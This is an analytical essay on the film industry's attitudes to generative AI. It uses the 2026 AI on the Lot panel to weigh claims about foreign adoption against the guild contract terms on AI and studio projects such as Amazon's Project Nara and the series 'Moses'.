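# Hollywood's and foreign studios' attitudes to AI: the AI on the Lot 2026 panel and the evidence for its claims

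## The panel at AI on the Lot and what it argued

In May 2026, a panel at AI on the Lot, a conference in Culver City, California, about artificial intelligence in film and television, argued that studios and artists in other countries are more willing to use AI than Hollywood is, and that young American creatives may fall behind as a result. Roger Cheng, managing editor of the entertainment news site TheWrap, moderated the panel. In an article that week, *Hollywood’s AI Aversion Could Have Consequences for the Next Generation*, he called AI "a dirty word" in Hollywood and a source of worry about American jobs. He wrote that creatives elsewhere are more open to it, which could give them an edge as AI becomes more central to media.

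"Hollywood" covers two groups here: the major American studios and streaming companies, and the unionized writers, directors, actors and crews who work for them. The two groups often want different things from AI, so a claim that Hollywood is averse to AI can be true of the workers but not the companies.

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from many existing examples (its training data) and produces text, images, sound or video from instructions. In an AI-generated production, the software makes most or all of the pictures. In an AI-assisted production, people film or animate by conventional means and use AI for some tasks, such as planning shots, effects or dubbing.

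Cheng's second article about the conference, TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*, has examples of both. "Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh", an Indian series based on a Sanskrit epic, is AI-generated throughout. "The Old Stories: Moses", an American Biblical series starring Ben Kingsley, is AI-assisted. Actors performed on a stage in front of large screens while AI produced the scenery in near-real time. The short film "Dear Upstairs Neighbors" is also AI-assisted. Its animators drew the frames themselves, then used a Google model to enhance them in a style that the director, Connie He, had trained it on. The director thought the process had probably cost more than ordinary animation would have.

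Some productions are hard to classify as either AI-generated films or films that use AI in production. Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, promotes an hour-long Korean film with real actors in which AI supplied nearly everything else on screen. The distinction still matters for the panel's argument, because a studio can refuse to make AI-generated films while using AI in every department.

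### The conference

Todd Terrazas, Ian Eck and Mike Gioia started AI on the Lot in 2023, the year the Writers Guild of America went on strike and AI became one of the industry's most contentious subjects. Gioia told CGTN (2026), the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, that the founders wanted to bring together film-makers, effects artists, technology companies and researchers who were working on AI without ever talking to each other.

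AI on the Lot has grown quickly. The fourth conference ran on 27 and 28 May 2026 on the Amazon MGM Studios lot and at the Culver Theater. In *Hollywood experts weigh up opportunities and threats at AI conference*, Kay (2026) reports the organisers' count of 2,460 attendees, compared with 1,256 in 2025 and 600 in the launch year. The programme grew from half a day to two full days over the same period, according to *AI on the Lot Priming the Pump for AWE* (AR Insider, 2026), an attendee's report.

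The organisers openly want AI to win acceptance. Gioia told CGTN that the event is "all about legitimizing AI". He hopes to make Culver City the capital of AI film, and the city's council voted in March 2026 to back the event. Amazon MGM Studios hosted the 2026 edition and used it to announce three projects for a fund that gives film-makers access to Amazon's AI production tools.

One of those projects, "Punky Duck", drew the kind of reaction that the panel had gathered to discuss. The animator Jorge R. Gutierrez had planned to use the tools on it. TheWrap reports that after a wave of online anger he apologised and left the fund within two days of the announcement, and that someone edited his Wikipedia page to call him a sellout. This is better evidence of hostility to AI among American artists and their followers than anything Cheng quotes from the panel, but it does not show the attitude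 of the studio that had just offered him the tools.

### The panelists and their interests

Richard Chuang, who made most of the panel's argument about young people, co-founded Pacific Data Images, which later became PDI/DreamWorks, in the early 1980s. The biographies in *Richard Chuang*, from the history archive of ACM SIGGRAPH, the main professional society for computer graphics, credit him with writing the company's first renderer (the program that turns a digital scene into finished images). They also credit him with helping the studio grow from three people to more than a thousand artists. He shared in a 1998 Academy technical award for the studio's animation system, and he developed production capacity for DreamWorks Animation across Asia and Europe. He therefore knows first-hand how a new technique can become standard across an industry and how animation work can move between continents.

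Chuang's current stake in AI is hard to judge. SIGGRAPH Asia's *Richard Chuang*, which marks his 2025 lifetime achievement award, lists him as founder of a company called d1n0 but does not describe its business.

Stephan Vladimir Bugaj has a clear professional stake in AI. In February 2026 JioStar (2026), an Indian media group that claims more than 750 million weekly viewers across television and streaming, announced that it had hired him as senior vice-president for generative AI content and technology. C21Media's *Indian entertainment giant JioStar names its first senior VP for generative AI* notes that the post was new. Bugaj had earlier worked at Pixar, the game studio Telltale and the robot maker Hanson Robotics. "Mahabharat" came out in October 2025, before he joined JioStar, so on the panel he was presenting his employer's work rather than his own.

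Bugaj had made much the same argument before, in a promotional press release from Genvid, the New York company where he was then chief creative officer. *Emmy Award-Winning, Pixar Veteran Commercially Releases “The Seeker,” An AI Generated Film* announces a science-fiction film that he directed, with AI producing all the visuals and music and all but two of the voices. The AI credits cost less than $2,000, which doesn't include labour. The release also launches Genvid's AI production platform for studios. In it, Bugaj forecasts that a generative AI film will win an Oscar by 2029 and says that creatives must master the tools "or get left behind like all those who refused to learn CGI". He also says, more frankly than AI vendors usually do, that generative AI is already eliminating jobs in film, television and games.

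Bugaj (2026) argued in *Beyond the Algorithm*, an interview with the Motion Picture Association (the American studios' trade body), that human judgment and copyright protection remain essential. He also named India's openness to innovation as one of the reasons he found it such an exciting market for AI storytelling.

Mrinalini Rao is head of research in international markets and growth at Google, a job that gives her a wide view of how people outside the United States use technology. Google also sells generative AI to film-makers in those markets, and the Korean film is one of the examples that Google Cloud promotes.

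Christian Schussler (spelled Schüssler in Norwegian sources) runs the Norwegian AI studio Reimagine and has spent several years persuading Nordic film-makers to try the technology. In October 2024 he and his colleague Niklas Røseth organised a workshop where 12 film-makers and technologists had 48 hours to make short films entirely with AI (Nordisk Film & TV Fond, *AI short film in 48 hours Odradenk*). A month later he helped to launch an AI conference in Oslo for more than 200 people in the industry. He argued there that the Nordic industry has to understand AI if it wants to help shape it (Nordisk Film & TV Fond, *Nordic talents shaped the AI future in Oslo*).

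At least three of the four panelists worked for companies that make AI productions or sell the tools for them. People in that position know who is buying and who is experimenting, so their reports deserve to be taken seriously. But they also see enthusiasts more often than people who stay away, and they benefit if American studios believe they are falling behind. Their claims about adoption therefore need to be checked against independent figures.

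### What the panelists said about each country

The panel's main example from India was "Mahabharat", a full AI-generated season that JioStar, a major company, had already released. Bugaj conceded that viewers had not liked it as much as JioStar had hoped. Rao added that India was building a national AI model on local data and imagery.

Bugaj also spoke for China, though nobody on the panel worked for a Chinese company. He put the country's domestic AI animation industry at $20 billion. He told Cheng that India and China together had "two and a half billion audience members" outside North America. That figure is not far below the two countries' combined population, so it can only describe potential viewers of AI productions and gives little indication of how many people watch them.

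Rao's examples from South Korea were a government project to produce an AI textbook for students and a K-pop company whose fans were helping to create an AI star. Schussler's remark about Norway was milder than the rest. He said a strong education system had let people there take a more nuanced view of AI, but such a view could as easily lead a film-maker to reject an AI tool as to adopt it.

The panelists also saw benefits unrelated to competition. Cheap production could support projects that no studio would finance because their audiences are too small, and locally trained models could depict cultures that American and Chinese models get wrong.

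Chuang, giving an American example, said students at one school in Northern California had signed a petition to ban AI. He attributed such fears to widespread misinformation and warned that they could leave the next generation of creatives behind. He held teachers more responsible than students, saying, "I blame a lot of educators for not educating them properly." He thought American educators knew less about AI than they should. He wanted universities to hold AI classes for their professors, who he said need to learn the technology's limits, the guardrails it requires and how to benefit from it "rather than running away from it".

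The proposed remedy does not clearly fit the problem. Cheng's article does not name the school, give the number of signatures or report the students' reasons. If they were high-school pupils, classes for university professors would not reach their teachers. More importantly, the article gives no example of a false belief the students held. Some objections to AI rest on mistakes about how it works, and a better-informed teacher could correct those. But a student who wants to work in animation and expects AI to reduce the number of jobs is not obviously misinformed, since Bugaj had said in the Genvid release that it was already doing so. Learning more about AI might not change that student's mind.

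Some students in Norway are wary of AI too. At the Oslo conference that Schussler helped to start, Leif Holst Jensen, dean of the film, television and games faculty at Inland Norway University of Applied Sciences, told Nordisk Film & TV Fond that many politically active students were conservative about AI. He said they feared it would replace their professors or grade their exams. The fund's survey of Nordic scriptwriters, from June 2024, found that only a third of respondents used AI. Both pieces of evidence are old for a subject that changes so fast, and Norwegian opinion may have shifted since. Still, they make it risky to contrast one Californian petition with a general impression of Norway.

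### The argument in steps

No panelist laid the argument out formally, at least in Cheng's accounts. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Studios, artists and schools in several other countries are adopting AI faster than their American counterparts.
2. People who adopt AI earlier, or learn about it at school, become better at using it.
3. As AI takes a larger part in production, skill with it will increasingly decide which creatives get work internationally.
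4. American aversion to AI will therefore leave the next generation of American creatives at a disadvantage.

Of the claims listed, the panel offered evidence only for faster adoption abroad. That evidence is a handful of examples of different things: a company released a series in India, a ministry commissioned a textbook in South Korea, and some students signed a petition in California. A fair comparison would compare Indian studios with American studios and Korean classrooms with American ones, but nobody on the panel seems to have tried that.

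Early adoption plausibly builds skill, since people generally get better at tools they use every day, but the panel's argument depends on how long early adopters keep their lead. The argument is in tension with the usual sales pitch that AI film-making tools are easy to use. Gioia told CGTN that "a kid in a basement" would soon be able to produce work with far higher production value, and Genvid promises in its release that its software will make the craft a lot easier to learn. If that is right, an American who ignores AI at 19 could catch up at 23 without much trouble. Kay reports that Ryan Kavanaugh, whose company Acme AI & FX had 12 projects in production, told the conference that film-makers need real production experience to get the most out of AI. That would make AI skill harder to acquire, but much of what Kavanaugh describes is ordinary film-making experience, which students can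 gain without using AI.

The claim that skill with AI will decide who gets work rests on a forecast that Cheng's article takes as given. Bugaj's comparison with CGI offers a reason for the forecast, but Bugaj made it in the press release and, so far as the record shows, not on the panel. Others at the conference held similar views, including Albie Hecht, a former president of film and television entertainment at Nickelodeon, who urged people to learn AI quickly and "use it as a tool before it uses you as a tool".

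American and foreign creatives also have to be competing for the same work. They often are in animation and effects, as Chuang's years of building production across Asia and Europe for DreamWorks illustrate. But an Indian team can become very good at making mythological series in short episodes for Indian viewers without taking a job from anyone in Los Angeles.

The conclusion also conflates studios' aversion to AI with students' aversion. The panel's theme was Hollywood, but Chuang's example was a school, and what students think may not match what studios do. Within about a week, Cheng published one article about Hollywood's aversion to AI and another about its growing appetite for it, and the second describes AI as firmly entrenched there. Both articles can be right if the companies are adopting AI while many artists resist. In that case, the worry about young Americans who refuse to learn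 AI may be justified, but foreign studios have little to do with it, because those young people would lose work first to other Americans.

### Who was heard and who was not

Cheng's two articles appear to be the only public accounts of the discussion. AI on the Lot's event page gives the dates, venues and kinds of people who attend, but doesn't list the sessions. Kay and AR Insider reported from the conference but wrote about other sessions. No recording seems to be available.

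This matters because so much of what Cheng wrote is paraphrase. He says that the panelists each noted a readier embrace of AI around the world, but he attributes the warning that American creatives may fall behind to Chuang alone. He paraphrases that warning, then repeats it in his own voice as a key takeaway. Chuang's direct quotations are about educators. It is not known whether Rao or Schussler would have endorsed the warning, and Bugaj's agreement is an inference from what he said elsewhere.

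None of the four represented the guilds, the American film and television unions such as the Writers Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. People who favour limits on AI did attend the conference, including Ted Tremper, executive director of the Creators Coalition on AI, who gave a session on the creative community's fight for AI standards. AR Insider reports that the director Daniel Kwan and others founded the coalition to press for shared standards and for ethical and artistic protections wherever film-makers use AI, and Natalie Portman and Margot Robbie have added their names. Tremper was not on Cheng's panel, and Cheng's articles don't mention anyone there answering Chuang on behalf of the artists and students he thought were misinformed.

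## The view that American caution protects artists

Chuang blamed misinformation for young Americans' hostility to AI. But most of the case for limiting AI in film is about permission, pay and authorship, so it would stand even if everyone involved understood the technology perfectly.

### The case for limits

In 2023 screenwriters worried that studios would have AI produce a first draft and then hire a writer only to revise it. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), an article from a Harvard law journal, explains that revision pays much less than original writing. A bad AI draft would arguably be worse for the writer than a good one, because the writer would have to rewrite most of the film for the smaller fee. Mike Schur, who created "The Good Place" and sat on the bargaining committee of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), feared that the studios might decide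 before the next negotiations, in 2026, that they didn't need writers at all. The studios instead signed a new contract with the guild.

Credit brings writers recognition and residuals, which are further payments they receive when a company reuses a film or episode. If an AI draft counted as the source of a script, the writer who rewrote it could lose income for years.

Actors fear losing control of their likeness. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real performer's face, body or voice. A studio that has one can put the actor into scenes they never performed, so it has less reason to pay for another day on set. Stars can negotiate their own protection, but background actors usually can't.

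The complaint about training data also covers artists who never work on a production that uses AI. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page of guidance for members, accuses AI companies of theft for training models on writers' work without consent. In October 2026 the guild joined the actors', directors' and musicians' unions in a court brief supporting The New York Times in its suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. This is worse than an ordinary dispute over unpaid use because the tools may compete with the people whose work trained them.

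American courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work without permission amounts to "theft". In June 2025 two California judges found that AI companies' training was fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, though one added that such copying would often be illegal. In November 2025 the WGA joined a brief defending a federal district court's decision against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. That tool was not generative AI, so the decision did not settle whether training generative AI is fair use. Screenwriters can rarely sue, because studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission. This helps explain why the WGA wrote to the heads of seven studios in December 2024 asking them to act.

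The unions seem to understand the technology. The WGA's rules separate generative AI from the older kinds that effects artists have long used, and a guild committee collects members' experiences of AI at work. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) went further in 2026 and got the studios to pay for a programme to improve its members' AI skills, which is close to what Chuang wanted universities to do for their professors. Many individual artists may still hold mistaken beliefs about AI, but their unions have studied it closely enough to negotiate over the details.

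### What the 2023 strikes won

The writers went back to work after 148 days on strike, according to WGA (2023), the guild's summary of the deal. Under the deal's AI terms, AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar work.

If a studio generates a screenplay with AI and gives it to a writer to fix, it must disclose that AI produced the draft and pay the writer as the screenplay's first writer, not at the rewrite rate. The AI draft can't count as source material when the guild decides credits. Nor can it cost the writer "separated rights", which the originator of a story keeps and which include payments for sequels. The studio can still generate the draft, but it no longer saves money on the writer.

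Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to. A writer explaining the terms in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* called this "us being open to the future", but added that every writer he knew loathed the technology.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023. SAG-AFTRA (2023) lists informed consent and pay for digital replicas of living or dead performers among its gains, whether the studio makes the replicas on set or from other material. A producer also needs consent to put a performer's name and features into a prompt if the resulting character's eyes, ears, nose or mouth are recognisably the performer's.

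The consent rules had gaps. Producers could use a replica to alter a performance without asking again, provided they stayed within what the actor had "scripted, performed and/or recorded". They could also use one to dub the actor into another language without permission.

The directors reached their 2023 agreement without a strike, and it was the first union deal to cover AI, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. Studios may not delegate directors' work to generative AI. They must also consult the director before using it in connection with a film's creative elements, according to the DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026). This is weaker than requiring the director's consent, and the guild's guidance does not mention a veto.

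### What changed in 2026

All three guilds signed four-year agreements in 2026 and kept their 2023 protections. The writers' contract runs to 1 May 2030 and the other two to 30 June 2030.

The writers gained least on AI. WGA (2026), the full text of the new terms, adds one duty. A company must notify the guild in writing if an outside firm pays it for permission to train a commercial, publicly available AI system on members' scripts in order to create new outputs. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any", but writers get no right to refuse and no set payment. As worded, the duty does not cover a studio that trains its own model or licenses scripts to an affiliated company. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* judged that licensing scripts for training had become only "slightly more onerous",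 which seems fair.

The actors gained much more. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms, which members later ratified with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily. These are the main changes on replicas:

- Studios can now build a replica from ordinary footage of the film, without scanning the actor. The agreement makes clear that actors have the same rights over these replicas as over scanned ones.
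- Producers may still alter a performance without fresh consent if the change stays within the script. But "script" now means one that the actor had received by the last day he or she performed the scene, so a studio can't rewrite the scene later and call the new version scripted.
- Producers will need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica. This applies to productions that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027.
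- If a producer uses a replica that it did not create, such as one the actor already had, it must pay at least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them. Previously the two sides could agree any fee.
- During a strike, producers may not use a replica if that use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work.
- A producer that transfers a replica to another company stays responsible for how that company treats it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the same duties in writing.

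The agreement also tightens the rules on "synthetics", AI-made characters that pass for human actors without being recognisable copies of anyone. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, whose appearance in 2025 caused an uproar. Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly tax", which would require a producer who cast a synthetic to pay a fund what a union actor would have earned in the role. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, two studio sources said the studios would not consider the tax because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical.

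Producers accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They said they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must also show that a replica of a real actor could not add the same value, notify the union, and bargain with it. If the talks fail, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

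The two sides left "significant additional value" undefined. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty deters companies, since they can't know how an arbitrator will rule. He also expects the process to take about a month, which a production with actors and stages booked would have to plan around. The uncertainty and delay may well discourage a studio from replacing one actor in a conventional film. They would matter less to a studio planning an all-synthetic cast, because it would save far more and have fewer bookings to protect.

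The directors' guild sums up the 2026 change as "footage is footage," meaning that the director has the same authority over a shot whether a camera or a computer made it. Studios must tell directors about AI use while negotiating their employment. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a comparison of the three agreements by the law firm Jackson Lewis, notes that the directors also secured notice when a studio licenses their work for training. The actors won nearly the same clause as the writers.

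The unions got strong terms on some of their complaints and weak ones on others. Actors now have considerable control over copies of their own faces. But on AI training, which the WGA describes as theft, all three unions settled for being told about certain licences.

### Where to draw the line

The contracts contain no general test for when AI stops being an artist's tool and starts replacing the artist. In August 2026 a group convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy, who ran Lucasfilm until January of that year, proposed one. Rushfield (2026), who attended the group's meetings, traces its history in *First Look*. Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, began holding the meetings privately in November 2023, just after the strikes. The first was at the Los Angeles studio of Refik Anadol, an artist who works with AI, and later ones were at the institute, whose trustees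 include studio heads and all the guilds. About 120 people took part in the August event that produced the group's first public statement.

The document is called "Human Generative Workflows". According to a summary by magpie.ae, it sorts uses of AI by how much control a person keeps:

- Utility tools do technical jobs such as removing visual noise or sharpening an image. Editing software already includes many of them.
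- In a human generative workflow, artists direct generative models closely, adapt them to their own original work and revise the results in detail.
- Machine-generative work comes purely from prompts and substitutes for human voices, performances or stories.

The group expects copyright to protect work made in the first two ways but probably not the third, in which the machine determines the specific expression. The US Copyright Office similarly concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be an author. This gives studios a selfish reason to keep artists in charge, since anyone could copy a film that copyright doesn't protect.

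The framework's example of a human generative workflow is "Dear Upstairs Neighbors", whose animators drew the frames before a Google model enhanced them. It is a good example of artistic control, but it doesn't answer the complaint about training data. When a model is adapted to an artist's own drawings, a company has already trained it, usually on enormous amounts of other people's work, so an animator could control every frame and still rely on material whose makers never agreed to its use. The framework is also voluntary, and as magpie.ae points out, film-makers may not be the ones who decide these questions.

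The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, has also chosen to judge human authorship instead of banning AI. In April 2025 it announced that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination, and that members would consider how central a human was to the creative authorship. Under that rule, a film-maker could use AI extensively and still win if voters saw the work as the film-maker's own. The Academy may since have tightened the rule. *Hollywood AI Strategy* (2026), an automated news digest from May 2026, lists "Oscars human authorship" among recent developments but does not give the wording.

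### Jorge R. Gutierrez and social pressure

Gutierrez, who directed the animated film "The Book of Life", lost his place in an AI project without anyone accusing him of breaking a union rule. Amazon MGM Studios announced on 27 May 2026 that "Punky Duck" would join its AI fund. Albert Cheng, the studio's head of AI, said at the time that the fund would "position human creativity at the center" of its work with AI. The announcement immediately drew angry responses.

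The next day Gutierrez wrote on X that he had meant to showcase new and experienced artists "driving this new tech". He apologized to those he had upset and promised "to do better". TheWrap reports that he left the fund a day later.

The published terms of the three guild agreements do not forbid film-makers to accept AI tools from a studio. The writers' contract expressly lets members use AI with the company's consent, and the directors' contract is written on the assumption that some directors will oversee AI footage. Gutierrez's critics were applying a stricter standard than the unions had negotiated.

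They also enforced it against the artist, whereas a guild contract binds the company, which can argue its case before an arbitrator. Gutierrez bore the consequences, while Amazon kept its fund. He hadn't yet shown how he would use the tools, so his critics could not have known whether "Punky Duck" would resemble "Dear Upstairs Neighbors" or something made from prompts. His stated aim of putting artists in charge of the technology was much the same as the one Kennedy's group published three months later, which was better received.

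Supporters of the backlash could reply that contracts change slowly and that a famous artist's name helps a studio make AI respectable. Refusing to lend that name is one of the few ways that artists with no seat in negotiations can apply pressure. That's a reasonable argument for criticising Gutierrez, though it is harder to see which artists his withdrawal protected. One likely effect is that others who use AI will keep quiet about it. If so, public hostility is a poor guide to how much AI American artists use.

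### Refusal and privilege

Some prominent directors have rejected generative AI or set firm limits on its use. Guillermo del Toro told NPR he would "rather die" than use it in his work. The Hollywood Reporter India's *The AI Revolution Hollywood is Fearing is Already Here* repeats the remark and also quotes James Cameron, who called AI-generated actors "horrifying", and Steven Spielberg, who opposes any use of AI that replaces creative people. Cameron joined the board of the AI company Stability AI in 2024, so his objection doesn't come from unfamiliarity with the technology.

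The Indian director Shakun Batra, whose company Jouska AI makes advertisements and develops films with generative tools, says he understands such concerns but thinks they come from a privileged position. "They are speaking from the top of a very established industry," he told the magazine. He asked readers to think of an 18-year-old in the state of Madhya Pradesh who wants to make films but has no access to studios, actors or money. He said that person won't wait ten years for permission.

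Batra is right about del Toro's position. A director with del Toro's reputation can refuse AI and still find the money for sets, creature effects and a large crew, while a beginner who refuses it may be unable to make a film at all. This is a good reason not to make one director's refusal a rule for everyone, and del Toro was in any case speaking about his own work.

This argument is weaker as a reply to the guilds. Their rules on rewrite fees and replicas matter most to working writers and minor actors, who are not at the top of the industry. The rules restrain large companies that employ other people, and they don't stop a teenager in India or Ohio from making a film at home with AI. The same article reports that conglomerates and well-funded production houses are making India's most ambitious bets on AI, so the beginner in Madhya Pradesh may not benefit most from a market without limits.

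### Whether limits send work abroad

The biggest weakness of the American approach is that a guild contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a studio in Mumbai or Shanghai that works only for itself has signed nothing. The Hollywood Reporter India says that India has no unions strong enough to slow the adoption of AI. In 2025 the Indian company Eros re-released the 2013 romance "Raanjhanaa" with an AI-generated happy ending, over the objections of its director and star, and the consensus in the industry was that this was probably legal. American artists can cite the case as proof that they need contracts, but it might also give producers who find those contracts burdensome a reason to work in India.

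Some American protections would still apply if work moved overseas. A studio bound by the SAG-AFTRA agreement will still need an actor's consent under the new rule to send the actor's replica to an overseas contractor for dubbing. Protections for jobs are much easier to avoid. A foreign company can fill a series with synthetic performers without bargaining with anyone, and could presumably then license it to an American streaming service.

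SAG-AFTRA's coverage is incomplete even in the United States. Micro-dramas, which are phone series with episodes of one to three minutes, fall under looser terms that leave actors' pay open to negotiation. If the major studios start making them on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask for talks. If the talks fail, it can only publish recommendations for actors who negotiate on their own.

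There is little sign so far that AI rules are driving productions out of the United States. The unions' proposals for keeping work in the country focus on tax. DGA (2026) reports that senior studio executives promised to lobby for a federal film and television tax incentive, and the Miami Herald's *DGA’s board backs tentative contract with major studios* adds that this lobbying must go beyond the efforts of their trade body. The direct cost of the AI rules looks small compared with the savings from a foreign tax credit. Sending a notice or holding a meeting costs almost nothing, and the studios rejected the Tilly tax, which could have cost them a lot.

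This is somewhat reassuring for people worried about work moving abroad, but less so for those relying on the contracts to save jobs. TheWrap's *Directors Guild Begins Final Stage of 2026 Hollywood Labor Contract Cycle* concludes that the DGA has little ability to halt the rise of AI. Tougher limits might protect more work on each production made in America, but also give studios a stronger reason to make fewer American productions.

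Jon Erwin, whose company made "The Old Stories: Moses", argued at AI on the Lot that AI would bring production back to Hollywood by making more projects affordable. To people worried about losing their jobs in Los Angeles, he replied, "What jobs?" He was promoting his own method, but if he is even partly right, a blanket refusal of AI would mean less work in Los Angeles. The guild agreements do not refuse AI outright, though, and Erwin himself has a limit. When the screenwriter Paul Schrader called at the conference for an AI protagonist, Erwin disagreed, saying, "Collaborating with the actor is my line in the sand."

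## The view that Hollywood has already adopted AI

It is hard to say what "Hollywood" thinks of AI, because Hollywood includes both Jon Erwin and the people who drove Jorge Gutierrez out of Amazon's fund. The main factual objection to the panel is that the large American companies had mostly overcome their reluctance about AI by the time it met, though many well-known artists were still denouncing AI publicly.

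### From the audience to the stage

Studios' behaviour at AI on the Lot changed quickly. In 2023 studio executives sat silently in the audience and took notes while independent film-makers described their experiments, according to TheWrap's *The Great Pivot* (2025). Staff from at least 100 studios came in 2024 but still said nothing publicly. In 2025 three Amazon executives gave a talk about using generative AI, which Todd Terrazas, one of the conference's founders, called "this very taboo topic". Amazon MGM Studios hosted the conference in 2026.

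Part of the reason was legal. Rachel Joy-Victor, co-founder of the AI studio FBRC AI, credited "clean" models, which their developers say they trained only on licensed material. A film company needs to own what it makes, and in 2023 few AI tools offered any assurance that it would.

Still, conference attendance and counts of AI studios are weaker evidence of adoption than what companies have built and released. A conference attracts people who are already interested. Terrazas estimated in 2025 that there were more than 200 AI studios, but he also said that some were older virtual-reality companies that had relabeled themselves, and that agencies used the AI label to win clients.

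### Amazon's fund and Project Nara

Amazon MGM Studios set up a division called AI Studios in autumn 2025. Its head, Albert Cheng, told Masunaga (2026) in *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* that Prime Video needs more original programmes and that Amazon would like to make them without spending more money. The division's main product is Project Nara, a production system that was still in testing in June 2026.

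Nara is a shared workspace for a film crew. Artists keep using the programs they already know, such as Maya and Blender for 3D animation, and AI agents connect these programs to a collection of video models. The system sends each task to the model that suits it best, according to TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund*. This is meant to keep a character's face and clothes from changing between shots, a common problem in AI video.

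Some of Nara's models come from other companies, and Amazon trained the rest on films and series it owns. The writers' 2026 contract doesn't cover a studio that trains its own model, so the writers of those films and series may never learn whether Amazon used their work.

Nara also records what people contributed to each production. Albert Cheng told the conference that this helps ensure Amazon can copyright the result and make money from it, according to Creative Tech Orbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*. In March, he said in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* that copyright protection required human input throughout the creative process. Amazon's promise that "human creativity leads" therefore rests partly on a legal requirement, and the promise could weaken if the law changed.

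The GenAI Creators' Fund pays for people to try these tools. It supports professional film-makers who are developing AI methods and gives grants to online creators who have large audiences but no access to professional equipment. It also offers start-ups advice from Amazon's staff. After Gutierrez withdrew "Punky Duck", two of the first three series remained, both animated and for children: "Cupcake & Friends", from BuzzFeed Studios, and "Love, Diana Music Hunters", from Albie Hecht, who had urged the conference to learn AI quickly. Amazon had not announced release dates or, according to The Decoder, disclosed the size of its grants. Albert Cheng said every project used human actors and voice talent.

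So Amazon had committed itself to AI as a company but had risked only a little of its programming on it. Its tools were also less polished than the announcements suggest. According to Amazon's own account of making the animated short "Flicker", artists drew the key images and built 3D models by hand, expecting AI to turn them quickly into finished pictures. The output kept drifting away from the designs, and the crew spent more time cleaning up mistakes than telling the story. An Amazon scientist eventually reduced the drift by finding a way to match the AI's output to the poses of the 3D characters, but few small studios have a scientist to call on.

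### How Erwin made "Moses"

"The Old Stories: Moses" is the most fully documented American case. On an ordinary virtual stage, the kind Disney's "The Mandalorian" made famous, actors perform in front of huge screens that display a digital landscape. A virtual art department spends months designing the landscape and loads it onto the screens on the day of the shoot, so the director has to settle most of the scenery long before the actors arrive.

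Erwin generated much of his scenery with AI. He says a new digital set takes three or four days instead of ten weeks, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. Once an image is on the screens, the crew can change the time of day or add background figures almost immediately. Editors and AI artists on the stage get the footage within minutes of a take and can show the cast a nearly finished version, so the director can repeat the take if something looks wrong. "Near-real time" is accurate for these changes and previews, but not for building a new set, which still takes days.

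The crew wrote prompts for 18 versions of the parting of the Red Sea and generated the water in less than an hour. Ben Kingsley then reacted to a tidal wave on a screen that surrounded him. In a palace scene, the columns were cardboard boxes, which AI covered with carvings. The set had room for only 20 extras, and AI added hundreds more.

Erwin told the conference that he prepared the series in three weeks and shot it in one. He had the idea over Christmas, wrote the script in January and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI. Amazon approved the series by the end of that month. Speed mattered because Kingsley was free only briefly before his next job.

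Erwin, who opposes replacing actors with AI, says that faces in his work are "always real". But he used AI to make Kingsley look younger, so the face on screen was partly synthetic, though the performance was real. AI also supplied extras, and without it the production would have had to hire actors or show fewer people in the scene. Erwin replies that nobody should compare "Moses" with a more expensive "Moses", because the series would not exist without AI. That is quite plausible here, given Kingsley's schedule, but it is too convenient as a general defence, since a studio could say the same of any production and nobody could check.

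### Savings and jobs

Estimates of how much AI saves vary widely, and nearly all come from people with something to sell. In April 2026, Erwin's company Wonder Project and Luma, a Californian developer of video models, launched Innovative Dreams, which offers the "Moses" method to other studios. TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* (2026) reports that Erwin, speaking at Cannes in May, described "Moses" as taking half the usual time and budget. That month he also told the Miami Herald that such work could cost less than 30% of the normal price, but declined to disclose any budgets. Albert Cheng thinks AI can cut the cost of a show to between a fifth and a half of the usual amount.

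The most specific figure is for Erwin's earlier Amazon series, "House of David". Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of its second season, said each episode cost less than $5 million, compared with the $12 million to $15 million that studios thought such a show required. The crew used AI in 400 shots that season, up from 70 in the first. But the studios' figure is an estimate for a version nobody made, and the saving may come partly from ordinary cost-cutting.

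Erwin also said that "Moses" employed 600 people in Los Angeles. The Miami Herald put the crew for the week's filming at 100. Both numbers could be right if Erwin was counting actors, editors, effects artists and suppliers over the life of the project, but neither account gives a counting method. The 600 may count someone who worked for two days the same as someone who worked for three months.

The same problem affects Albert Cheng's argument that AI will create jobs. He accepts that crews will be smaller, but says Amazon will make more productions, faster, so people will move between jobs more quickly and the total number of jobs will rise. Suppose a studio replaces a ten-week shoot for 200 people with five one-week shoots for 100 people each. The number of jobs rises from 200 to 500, but the total work falls from 2,000 weeks to 500, which matters more to a camera operator who pays rent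 by the month.

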